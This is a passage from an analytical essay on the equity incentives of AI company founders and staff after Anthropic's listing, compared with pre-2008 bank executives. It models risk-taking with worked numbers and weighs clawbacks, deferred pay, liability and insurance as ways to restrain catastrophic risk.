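| $41.50 | $38.59 | $0 |
| $83.00 | $80.09 | $0 |
| $124.50 | $121.59 | $41.50 |

If the share price is $83, the holder of an option to buy at $2.91 gains $41.50 if the price rises by half and loses $41.50 if it falls by half, just as a shareholder would. The holder of an option to buy at $83 gains the same amount from the rise but loses no payoff from the fall. An option's payoff can't go below zero, but this protects the holder of the $2.91 option only if the share price drops by more than 96%.

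So most of these options can be treated as plain shares when comparing Anthropic's staff with the bank executives, and their vega, or how much they gain from volatility, should be tiny. This is truer of early employees than of later ones, because the $2.91 exercise price is an average, and options granted after the company's value rose sharply may have much higher exercise prices.

### When they can sell

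After a company goes public, its insiders usually cannot sell their shares for some months because they have signed a lock-up, an agreement with the banks that manage the offering. Lock-ups are meant to keep heavy selling from pushing the price down, so they have little to do with making insiders careful.

The co-founders sold some of their shares in the offering. Novaknown reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. Together, the seven co-founders sold 23,648,646 shares, exactly the number Anthropic said existing holders would sell, so no other existing holder sold in the offering.

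Each co-founder sold only about 1.4% of their stake, while Fuld sold more than half of his Lehman shares over eight years. But $280 million would leave a co-founder extremely rich even if their remaining shares became worthless, and it is close to what Cayne made by selling Bear Stearns shares between 2000 and 2008, before adjusting for inflation.

Directors and officers who were not founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to about 315 million shares on the market from the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the limit as 10% of the group's locked-up shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion.

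How many of them sold is unknown. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the total does not reveal who the sellers were.

The remaining restrictions end in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule in the final prospectus:

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
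| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |
| In steps after later results | The rest |

The later batches include shares that outside investors own, so staff can sell fewer shares than those batches contain. In all, the agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that people could still obtain through options, stock units and convertible notes. MarketWatch expects the releases to continue over about a year.

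An Anthropic employee whose shares have vested will wait at most a year or so after the listing to sell them, compared with five years for each award at Bear Stearns and Lehman. Unvested awards tie people to the company for longer, but only until they have served the required time.

It is unknown how much, if anything, employees and co-founders made from private sales before the listing. For people who joined early, this could be the most important missing number.

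Future sales by directors and senior officers will be easier to follow, because those at listed American companies have to report their trades within two business days. Ordinary employees don't have to report their sales, however large.

Anthropic now also comes under the clawback rule for listed companies, but the rule does not cover options and shares that vest only because someone stayed in the job. Listed companies must also tell shareholders, in the papers for the annual meeting, whether they let staff hedge their shares. Anthropic has not been public long enough to have held an annual meeting.

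### Shares promised to charity

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. The pledges are voluntary and not legally binding, according to the registration statement cited in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At $83 a share, a co-founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left, still several times what Cayne held.

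The co-founders have promised a fraction of their shares rather than a sum of money, so the value of the gifts moves with the share price. If the price falls by 1%, each co-founder's stake loses $199 million, about $159 million of it from the planned gifts. Someone who cares a great deal about the causes would mind that loss, though perhaps not in the same way as losing their own savings.

Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership of what they contribute but advise on where the money goes. He can still vote the shares.

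Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into an entity it calls the Public Benefit Fund. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates a total of about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund and the co-founders' pledges account for about 13 of those 20 percentage points, so the rest must come from other commitments.

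Outsiders have reacted cautiously. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the fund but wanted to see evidence of what it would do. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

### Votes that do not depend on shares

In an ordinary company, an owner who sells shares also gives up votes. Anthropic has separated most of its co-founders' voting power from their financial stake. The co-founders own the same Class A shares that the public buys, which have one vote each, but most of their power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven own together. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on Anthropic's money.

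The co-founders can therefore sell or donate nearly all their other shares and keep control. Unless most of them agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days.

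The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the co-founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The founders' share normally decides the other three. Anthropic set up the Trust to help keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The current trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. A fifth seat is empty.

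Anthropic intends the trustees, who choose most of its directors, to be "financially disinterested", so they are not supposed to gain from a higher share price. This is nearly the opposite of the ownership argument, which is that the person with the most money at stake is the one to trust.

But the Trust has limited power. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. Their choice is also restricted for one designated seat. When the Trust fills that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let employees decide by vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the filing.

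Employees have a special class of shares for votes like this one. These shares pay nothing, but the people who cast the votes also hold more than $200 billion of equity that does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

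### Anthropic beside Bear Stearns and Lehman

The table values the bank chiefs' equity as of the end of 2006 and Anthropic equity at the offering price. The amounts the bank chiefs took out are in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns chief | Lehman chief | Anthropic co-founder | Average Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the equity stake | $1.06 billion | $0.91 billion | $19.9 billion | $44 million |
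| Percentage stake | About 5% | About 2% | About 1.3% | About 0.003% |
| Dollar stake | About $11 million | About $9 million | $199 million | About $440,000 |
| Taken out by selling shares | $289 million, 2000–2008 | $461 million, 2000–2008 | $280 million at the listing; earlier sales unknown | Unknown |
| Share of personal wealth | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but probably very high | Unknown |

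The last column does not describe any particular person. An engineer who joined in 2021 is in a very different position from one who joined in August 2026, who may have nothing to sell yet.

### Stakes in larger companies

A stake in Anthropic is almost entirely a bet on AI. Elon Musk's stake is more mixed because his AI company, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions. SpaceX listed in June 2026. Before it bought xAI, press reports put Musk's share of SpaceX at around 42%, a far larger percentage than any Anthropic co-founder holds in Anthropic. If xAI failed without doing wider damage, he would still own a large part of a rocket and satellite internet business.

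Equity is even more mixed at Google DeepMind, whose researchers receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million of Alphabet shares, and AI models account for a tenth of Alphabet's value. If the models became worthless and nothing else changed, the researcher would lose $500,000. An Anthropic employee with $5 million of shares would lose nearly all of it if Anthropic's models became worthless.

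Alphabet's shareholders also own part of Anthropic through Google. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Google's and Amazon's combined stakes in Anthropic at about $316 billion, more than twice what the seven co-founders hold.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the exception. He told a US Senate committee under oath in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received no shares when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. If he still has none, the ownership argument does not apply to him, although he has large investments in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

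After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft held about 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, owns equity.

OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares without waiting for the company to list on a stock market. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI was heading for a large public offering.

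### The price of speaking after leaving

Before a company goes public, its employees need its permission to sell their shares. It emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had given itself much more power than this over employees who left.

That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, which most people would regard as already theirs.

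Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as its systems became more capable. He refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity and to exclude people from the share sales it organized. Exclusion could be almost as bad as cancellation for former employees, because they had hardly any other way to sell equity in an unlisted company.

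Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies not to use such agreements or vested equity to stop people from raising concerns about risk.

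OpenAI seems never to have carried out the threat, and nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of it. But an employee with more equity would have had more to lose by speaking publicly about something dangerous they had seen. Listed shares are harder to use to keep former employees quiet, since they can sell them through any broker once the lock-up ends. Current employees of a listed company can still lose their unvested awards if they resign or are dismissed, and those awards may be worth many years' salary if the shares have risen twentyfold.

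## How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

The argument that executives with large equity stakes will avoid ruinous risks has a counterpart in debates about AI risk. Defenders of the leading AI companies often say that people like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would never build something they expected to kill everyone, because they and their families would die as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, often hear this objection. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, summarizes it as "If everyone dies, they die too" and then rejects it.

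People who doubt that AI developers have enough at stake usually begin with financial incentives. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, writes that each firm's liability is "capped at its ability to pay", so the firm has no financial reason to take more precautions beyond that point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes a "classic moral hazard" in which harm falls on users and the wider community while competition discourages developers from being careful.

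Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks other problems matter more than ability to pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, guesses that Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But Altman is a poor test of the ownership argument because he has said that he holds no equity in OpenAI.

Neither side makes much use of the evidence on bank executives. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) draws a lesson from 2008, but it is about the credit-rating agencies, which had reason to be lenient because the issuers of securities could choose among them. *The Rhetoric of Ruin* (2026), a blog post, cites a TED talk that recalled the financial crisis and describes the talk as prescient about today's AI leaders. That is only an analogy, and the five premises allow a closer comparison.

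### The five premises at AI companies

The premise that executives would lose a great deal if their company were ruined is stronger at Anthropic than it was at the banks. Anthropic's co-founders sold far less at the listing, relative to what they still hold, than Fuld or Cayne had sold before the crisis, and earlier private sales probably don't make up the difference. The premise is weaker for Musk and for researchers paid in Alphabet shares, because the value of their stakes depends less on AI.

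AI developers are less certain than the bank executives were to still hold their stakes when a loss comes. Anthropic's lock-ups end within about a year, much sooner than those at Bear Stearns and Lehman. A dangerous model could take longer than that to cause harm, for example if someone steals a copy and misuses it later. The co-founders also have less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because their control of the company rests on a separate share that they can keep even if they sell the others. So far, though, they have kept nearly all their shares.

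Debt could help make bad gambles profitable for bank shareholders because they could pass on part of any loss to lenders and deposit insurers. AI startups have no insured deposits and have raised most of their money by selling shares, including $81.3 billion from Anthropic's listing, according to Cameron. Their shareholders can therefore pass on less of a loss.

That advantage is shrinking. xAI borrowed $5 billion in mid-2025, and that October Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing, mostly debt, for a single data center site in Louisiana. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford told Cameron that Anthropic had only just started to make an operating profit, on thin margins, and had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Failing to pay for computing it has contracted to buy can bankrupt a company, just as defaulting on a loan can.

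In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. But in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released that week, Altman said that the government is in effect the insurer of last resort for anything that gets big enough, citing past financial crises.

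Trout thinks a rescue would happen only if the government faced a disaster too big to ignore and felt it could not do without the industry. He thinks the second condition is becoming more likely. A disaster might instead lead to a crackdown, and shareholders who expect a crackdown have a reason to be careful.

The possible gain is much larger at AI companies than at the banks. An Anthropic co-founder's stake became more than 20 times as valuable in 20 months. By Trout's figures, investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. High valuations also give shareholders more future profits to lose, but those profits depend on staying ahead of rivals, so protecting them can be a reason to hurry. On balance, this premise is probably weaker for AI companies than for the banks, even though AI companies have less debt.

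Executives at AI developers appear much more aware of the risk than financiers such as Cassano of AIG, who told investors he saw almost no danger. Before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and at an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

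However, a developer can know that AI could be dangerous without knowing whether a particular model is. Banks had been through earlier housing slumps, but no AI company has been through an AI catastrophe. Trout argues that startup founders tend to be overconfident, and that the company building the most powerful systems fastest is likely to underestimate the danger most. He adds that good intentions would not solve this. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. The premise therefore holds more strongly for AI risk in general than it did for the banks, but less strongly for any particular decision.

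The argument that equity stakes deter executives from taking excessive risks is harder to defend for AI developers than for banks. If bank chiefs did not know the crisis was coming, their stakes could not have deterred them. AI chiefs have described the danger of their work and continued it, so either their stakes are too weak a deterrent or they think that continuing reduces the danger.

The last premise, that what harms others will also reduce the value of the executive's stake, is much weaker for AI. Lenders bore much of the loss when a bank failed, but they had agreed to lend and could charge more for the risk. Weil points out that much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who never agreed to it, such as a company that someone else's AI system attacks. These people may not be the developer's customers, so customers' demand for safe products does little to protect them.

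The companies' growth has made them a little better able to pay for harm they cause. When Trout wrote, Anthropic's last valuation was about $60 billion, and he thought a sudden $20 billion bill could bankrupt most of the startups. According to Cameron, Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so it could probably raise $20 billion to pay its victims. But a company can't pay victims directly with its market value, which would fall steeply after a disaster. Weil compares possible harms with a company's liquidation value, which could be far below its market value if its main assets are its staff and its prospects.

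Anthropic and OpenAI also have legal duties that the banks did not. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding safety and security issues. These duties could prevent harm that an equity stake would not. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the law does not reduce what founders gain if a risky project succeeds. A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so the year before.

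### When the company fails and few others are hurt

An AI company could fail in many ways that would do little damage to anyone but its shareholders. It could spend too much on computing, lose its best researchers to a rival or publish false accounts. A founder with $20 billion of shares would bear much of the loss and so has good reason to prevent such failures, but the public needs less protection from them than from failures that harm outsiders.

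An equity stake may encourage speed over caution even when an accident could destroy the company. Trout thinks startup managers feel the risk of falling behind more strongly than any other. Suppose six more months of testing would remove a 1% chance of such an accident but give a rival a 5% chance of getting ahead and halving the company's value. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose, on average, $200 million by skipping the tests and $500 million by doing them. Doubling the stake doubles both losses, so the founder would still prefer to skip the tests.

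Harm to outsiders can also reduce the share price if it turns the public or regulators against the company. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash, not just the plant's owner. Trout writes that the operators realized they were "hostages of each other" and set up a body to inspect one another's plants. The industry regulated itself unusually successfully, under the threat of intervention by federal regulators.

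An AI company's shareholders have the same reason to fear an accident, but they would bear only part of the damage to the industry. If one of four equally valuable companies has an accident that cuts the value of all four by 30%, its shareholders bear a quarter of the loss. They therefore have too little reason to pay for precautions that would also protect their rivals.

### When the harm is far larger than the company

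Now imagine a company worth $1 trillion whose founder owns 2% of it, a stake of $20 billion. A new project has a 99% chance of raising the company's value by 10%. It also has a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $50 trillion of harm to other people. On average, the founder gains

0.99 × $2 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion = $1.78 billion

while outsiders lose

0.01 × $50 trillion = $500 billion.

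The numbers are only illustrative. For comparison, Weil cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Even if the company paid out its entire value, its victims would recover at most 2% of their losses. This is Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and it arises here even without debt.

The founder's stake does provide some restraint. The table shows how much by giving the highest chance of disaster at which the project would still look worthwhile. The figures for the cautious founder use the same assumption about satisfaction as the earlier examples and also assume $280 million of other wealth, about the value of the shares each Anthropic co-founder sold at the listing.

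| Whose gains and losses count | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A founder who cares only about the average payoff | 9.1% |
| A cautious founder with $280 million elsewhere | 2.1% |
| Shareholders and outsiders together | 0.2% |

If the chance of disaster were 5%, the cautious founder would refuse the project, as the ownership argument predicts. But if the chance were between 0.2% and 2.1%, the founder would go ahead even though the project does more harm than good on average. Reducing the assumed harm to $16 trillion raises the lower end of that range to only 0.6%.

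A larger stake does little to close this gap. If the founder owned 4% of the company, a cautious founder's limit would fall from 2.1% to 1.9%, and the limit for a founder who cares only about the average would not change. Selling shares matters more, since a founder who sold a tenth of the original stake for $2 billion would accept up to a 3.7% chance of disaster.

Even a very concentrated fortune would not be enough to make the cautious founder refuse the project. At a 1% chance of disaster, the founder would refuse only if their other assets were worth less than about $1.6 million. The Anthropic co-founders' other assets exceeded that amount once they sold shares at the listing, if not years before.

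Pledging wealth to charity could make a founder either more or less willing to take risks. A second billion dollars given to charity may do almost as much good as the first, so a founder who plans to give most of the stake away might reasonably focus on the average payoff, where the limit is 9.1%. But the same founder presumably cares about other people and would also count some of the $50 trillion. In that case, the restraint would come from concern for others, which the founder would have even without owning shares.

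The example leaves out what outsiders gain if the project succeeds. If they gained more than about $505 billion, perhaps from cheaper goods or new medicines, they would also benefit on average. A stake is also a poor guide to these benefits, because the founder profits from them only to the extent that the company can charge for them.

The founder would accept a much greater risk if the possible gain were large enough. At a 10% chance of losing the whole stake, the low end of Amodei's range for a catastrophe, the cautious founder would still go ahead if success raised the company's value by about 62%. At 25%, the value would have to rise a little more than fourfold, and Anthropic's value rose much more than that in the 20 months before its listing. However, Amodei's figures are for AI as a whole, not for one company's project, and a catastrophe on that scale might kill the founder as well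 as wipe out the shares.

### When the developer dies too

If a project kills its developer, the value of the developer's shares no longer matters to him or her. Call the chance of that *p*. Let *G* be how much better life would be if the project succeeds, and *L* what the developer loses by dying. A selfish developer goes ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

Shares increase *G* because they are worth more after a success. They add almost nothing to *L*. Wealth may give a person a slightly more enjoyable life to lose, but having $20 billion instead of $10 billion can't make that life much more enjoyable. So a larger stake gives the developer more reason to go ahead, and any restraint has to come from the fear of death.

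Fear of death can also be a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." The condition is ageing, which a superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, launching it can raise the life expectancy of people alive now even if the chance of catastrophe is 97%. For example, if people would otherwise live another 40 years and success would give them about 1,400, a 3% chance of success gives them an expected 42 years.

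Bostrom's more realistic models still often favor accepting a high risk, though he does not present 97% as acceptable. These models allow for safety improving with time and for extra years of life mattering less to people who already have many. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reaches the related conclusion that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

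The result depends on whose lives count, because a developer who risks his own life for a cure for ageing also risks other people's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner deciding for society, and finds that the planner would give up a substantial share of all consumption to avoid even an extinction risk that seems almost negligible. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and he writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström will live to 65.

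Developers may also think that stopping would not save them. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes someone who values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. If calling off a project would reduce the risk to that future by one percentage point, the reduction is worth less than a tenth of their career to them, and they will carry on if they would lose more than that by stopping. If rivals would build the same system anyway, stopping might reduce the risk by only a tenth of a point, which makes the reason to stop ten times weaker.

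Musk has reasoned this way in public. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as saying in 2025 that AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He also said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's site treats this as only part of the explanation. It puts more weight on optimism and on people in the field getting used to risks that would shock other engineers. Bridge designers, by comparison, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. The site also suggests that some executives who talk about extinction don't really believe in it. Having shares or years of life to lose can't do much to deter people who think this way.

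The best reply for the companies is that their leaders do fear a catastrophe and believe it would be more likely if less careful people led AI development. Outsiders can't test this by seeing that the companies keep developing AI, since both reckless and well-meaning developers would do that. Better evidence would be how much a company gives up for safety when a rival is close behind, for example by delaying a finished model.

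### Changing what developers stand to lose

Longer holding periods would make it more likely that developers still have their stakes when the loss comes. An AI company could make its founders and senior researchers keep their shares for some years after leaving, as Bhagat and Bolton proposed for bank executives. In the example, this would stop the founder from selling a tenth of the stake and then accepting a 3.7% chance of disaster instead of 2.1%. The limit would still be far above 0.2%. The holding requirement could also make staff more reluctant to speak out about dangers.

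A clawback tied to safety failures could do more, because it would reach money the founder has already taken out. It would strengthen the premise that the executive has a great deal to lose from ruin. The founder accepts a 1% chance of disaster only because the $280 million is safe. If a disaster could also take all but $1 million of it, the founder would refuse that risk. At that level of risk, exposing the $280 million to a clawback would deter the founder more than doubling the $20 billion stake.

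The difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety failure. A clawback for any serious incident would give executives a reason to hide incidents. It might work better if it applied when a company released a model without finishing the tests it had promised, or failed to report a problem it knew about.

Debt-like pay would address the balance between gains and losses, and unlike shares it would lose more value in a worse disaster. Suppose the $1 trillion company owes $50 billion, including deferred pay, and its assets are divided among victims and other creditors in proportion to what each is owed. The executive would lose about 5% of the deferred pay if the harm were $1 trillion, and about 80% if it were $5 trillion. This assumes that the company's assets keep their value, which is optimistic for a business that depends on future profits.

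Deferred pay would have to be about $182 billion, or nine times the founder's stake, to cancel the founder's average gain of $1.78 billion from the $50 trillion gamble. Debt-like pay could therefore restrain a founder only if it replaced most of the equity instead of being added to it. That would be easier to arrange for new senior staff than for founders who already own their shares.

Liability addresses the gap between the harm a company does to others and the loss in value of its executives' equity stakes. Weil wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover, and insurers would assess each developer, set the premium and require changes before agreeing to insure it. A major new training run would trigger a new assessment. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a Berkman Klein Center summary of one of his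 talks, says he would also scale the required cover with a model's dangerous capabilities and make developers strictly liable.

Compulsory insurance depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the group that insurance would probably not work on its own, because a company that does not have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

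Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the example, a fair premium for that much cover would be $200 million, of which the founder's share is $4 million. Halving the chance of disaster would save the company $100 million in premiums, but even without insurance it would save shareholders $5 billion on average by protecting the company itself. The premium therefore hardly changes the incentive for a company this large. A premium for the entire $50 trillion would be $500 billion, enough to stop the project, but no insurer could sell that policy.

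Insurance may do more to help developers see the risk. Trout argues that insurers are used to thinking about rare disasters and, unlike developers, are not racing to build AI. An insurer with $20 billion at stake gains nothing if the project makes the developer richer, so it has reason to insist on tests that an optimistic founder would skip. Weil adds that the precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, are largely the same as those against catastrophe. In July 2026, a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, revealed that safeguards had been weakened and containment had failed. Weil points out that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures.

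Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after near misses when the potential harm is too large to insure. Suppose a company's practices create a 0.01% chance of $50 trillion of harm, which is $5 billion on average, and a 10% chance of a smaller accident that exposes the problem. Damages of $50 billion for the smaller accident would make the company bear the full average cost of its risk. But if that accident did $1 billion of actual harm, the award would be 50 times as large, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For the 1% risk in the founder's example, the award would have to be $5 trillion, more than the company could pay. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the method fails if a catastrophe would probably come without warning.

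Friedman would make rival developers pay whatever the company at fault cannot. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Developers would therefore have a reason to watch one another. But four rivals worth $1 trillion each could cover at most 8% of a $50 trillion loss.

The nuclear industry has tried something similar. From 1975, American reactor operators had to share the cost of a major accident at any of their plants, but they would pay only after it happened. Trout notes that they did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident. He would therefore require AI developers to pay premiums in advance, preferably to an insurer they jointly own. Weil accepts that neither insurance nor unlimited liability can deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would leave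 no working courts, and he wants the government to oversee those risks directly.
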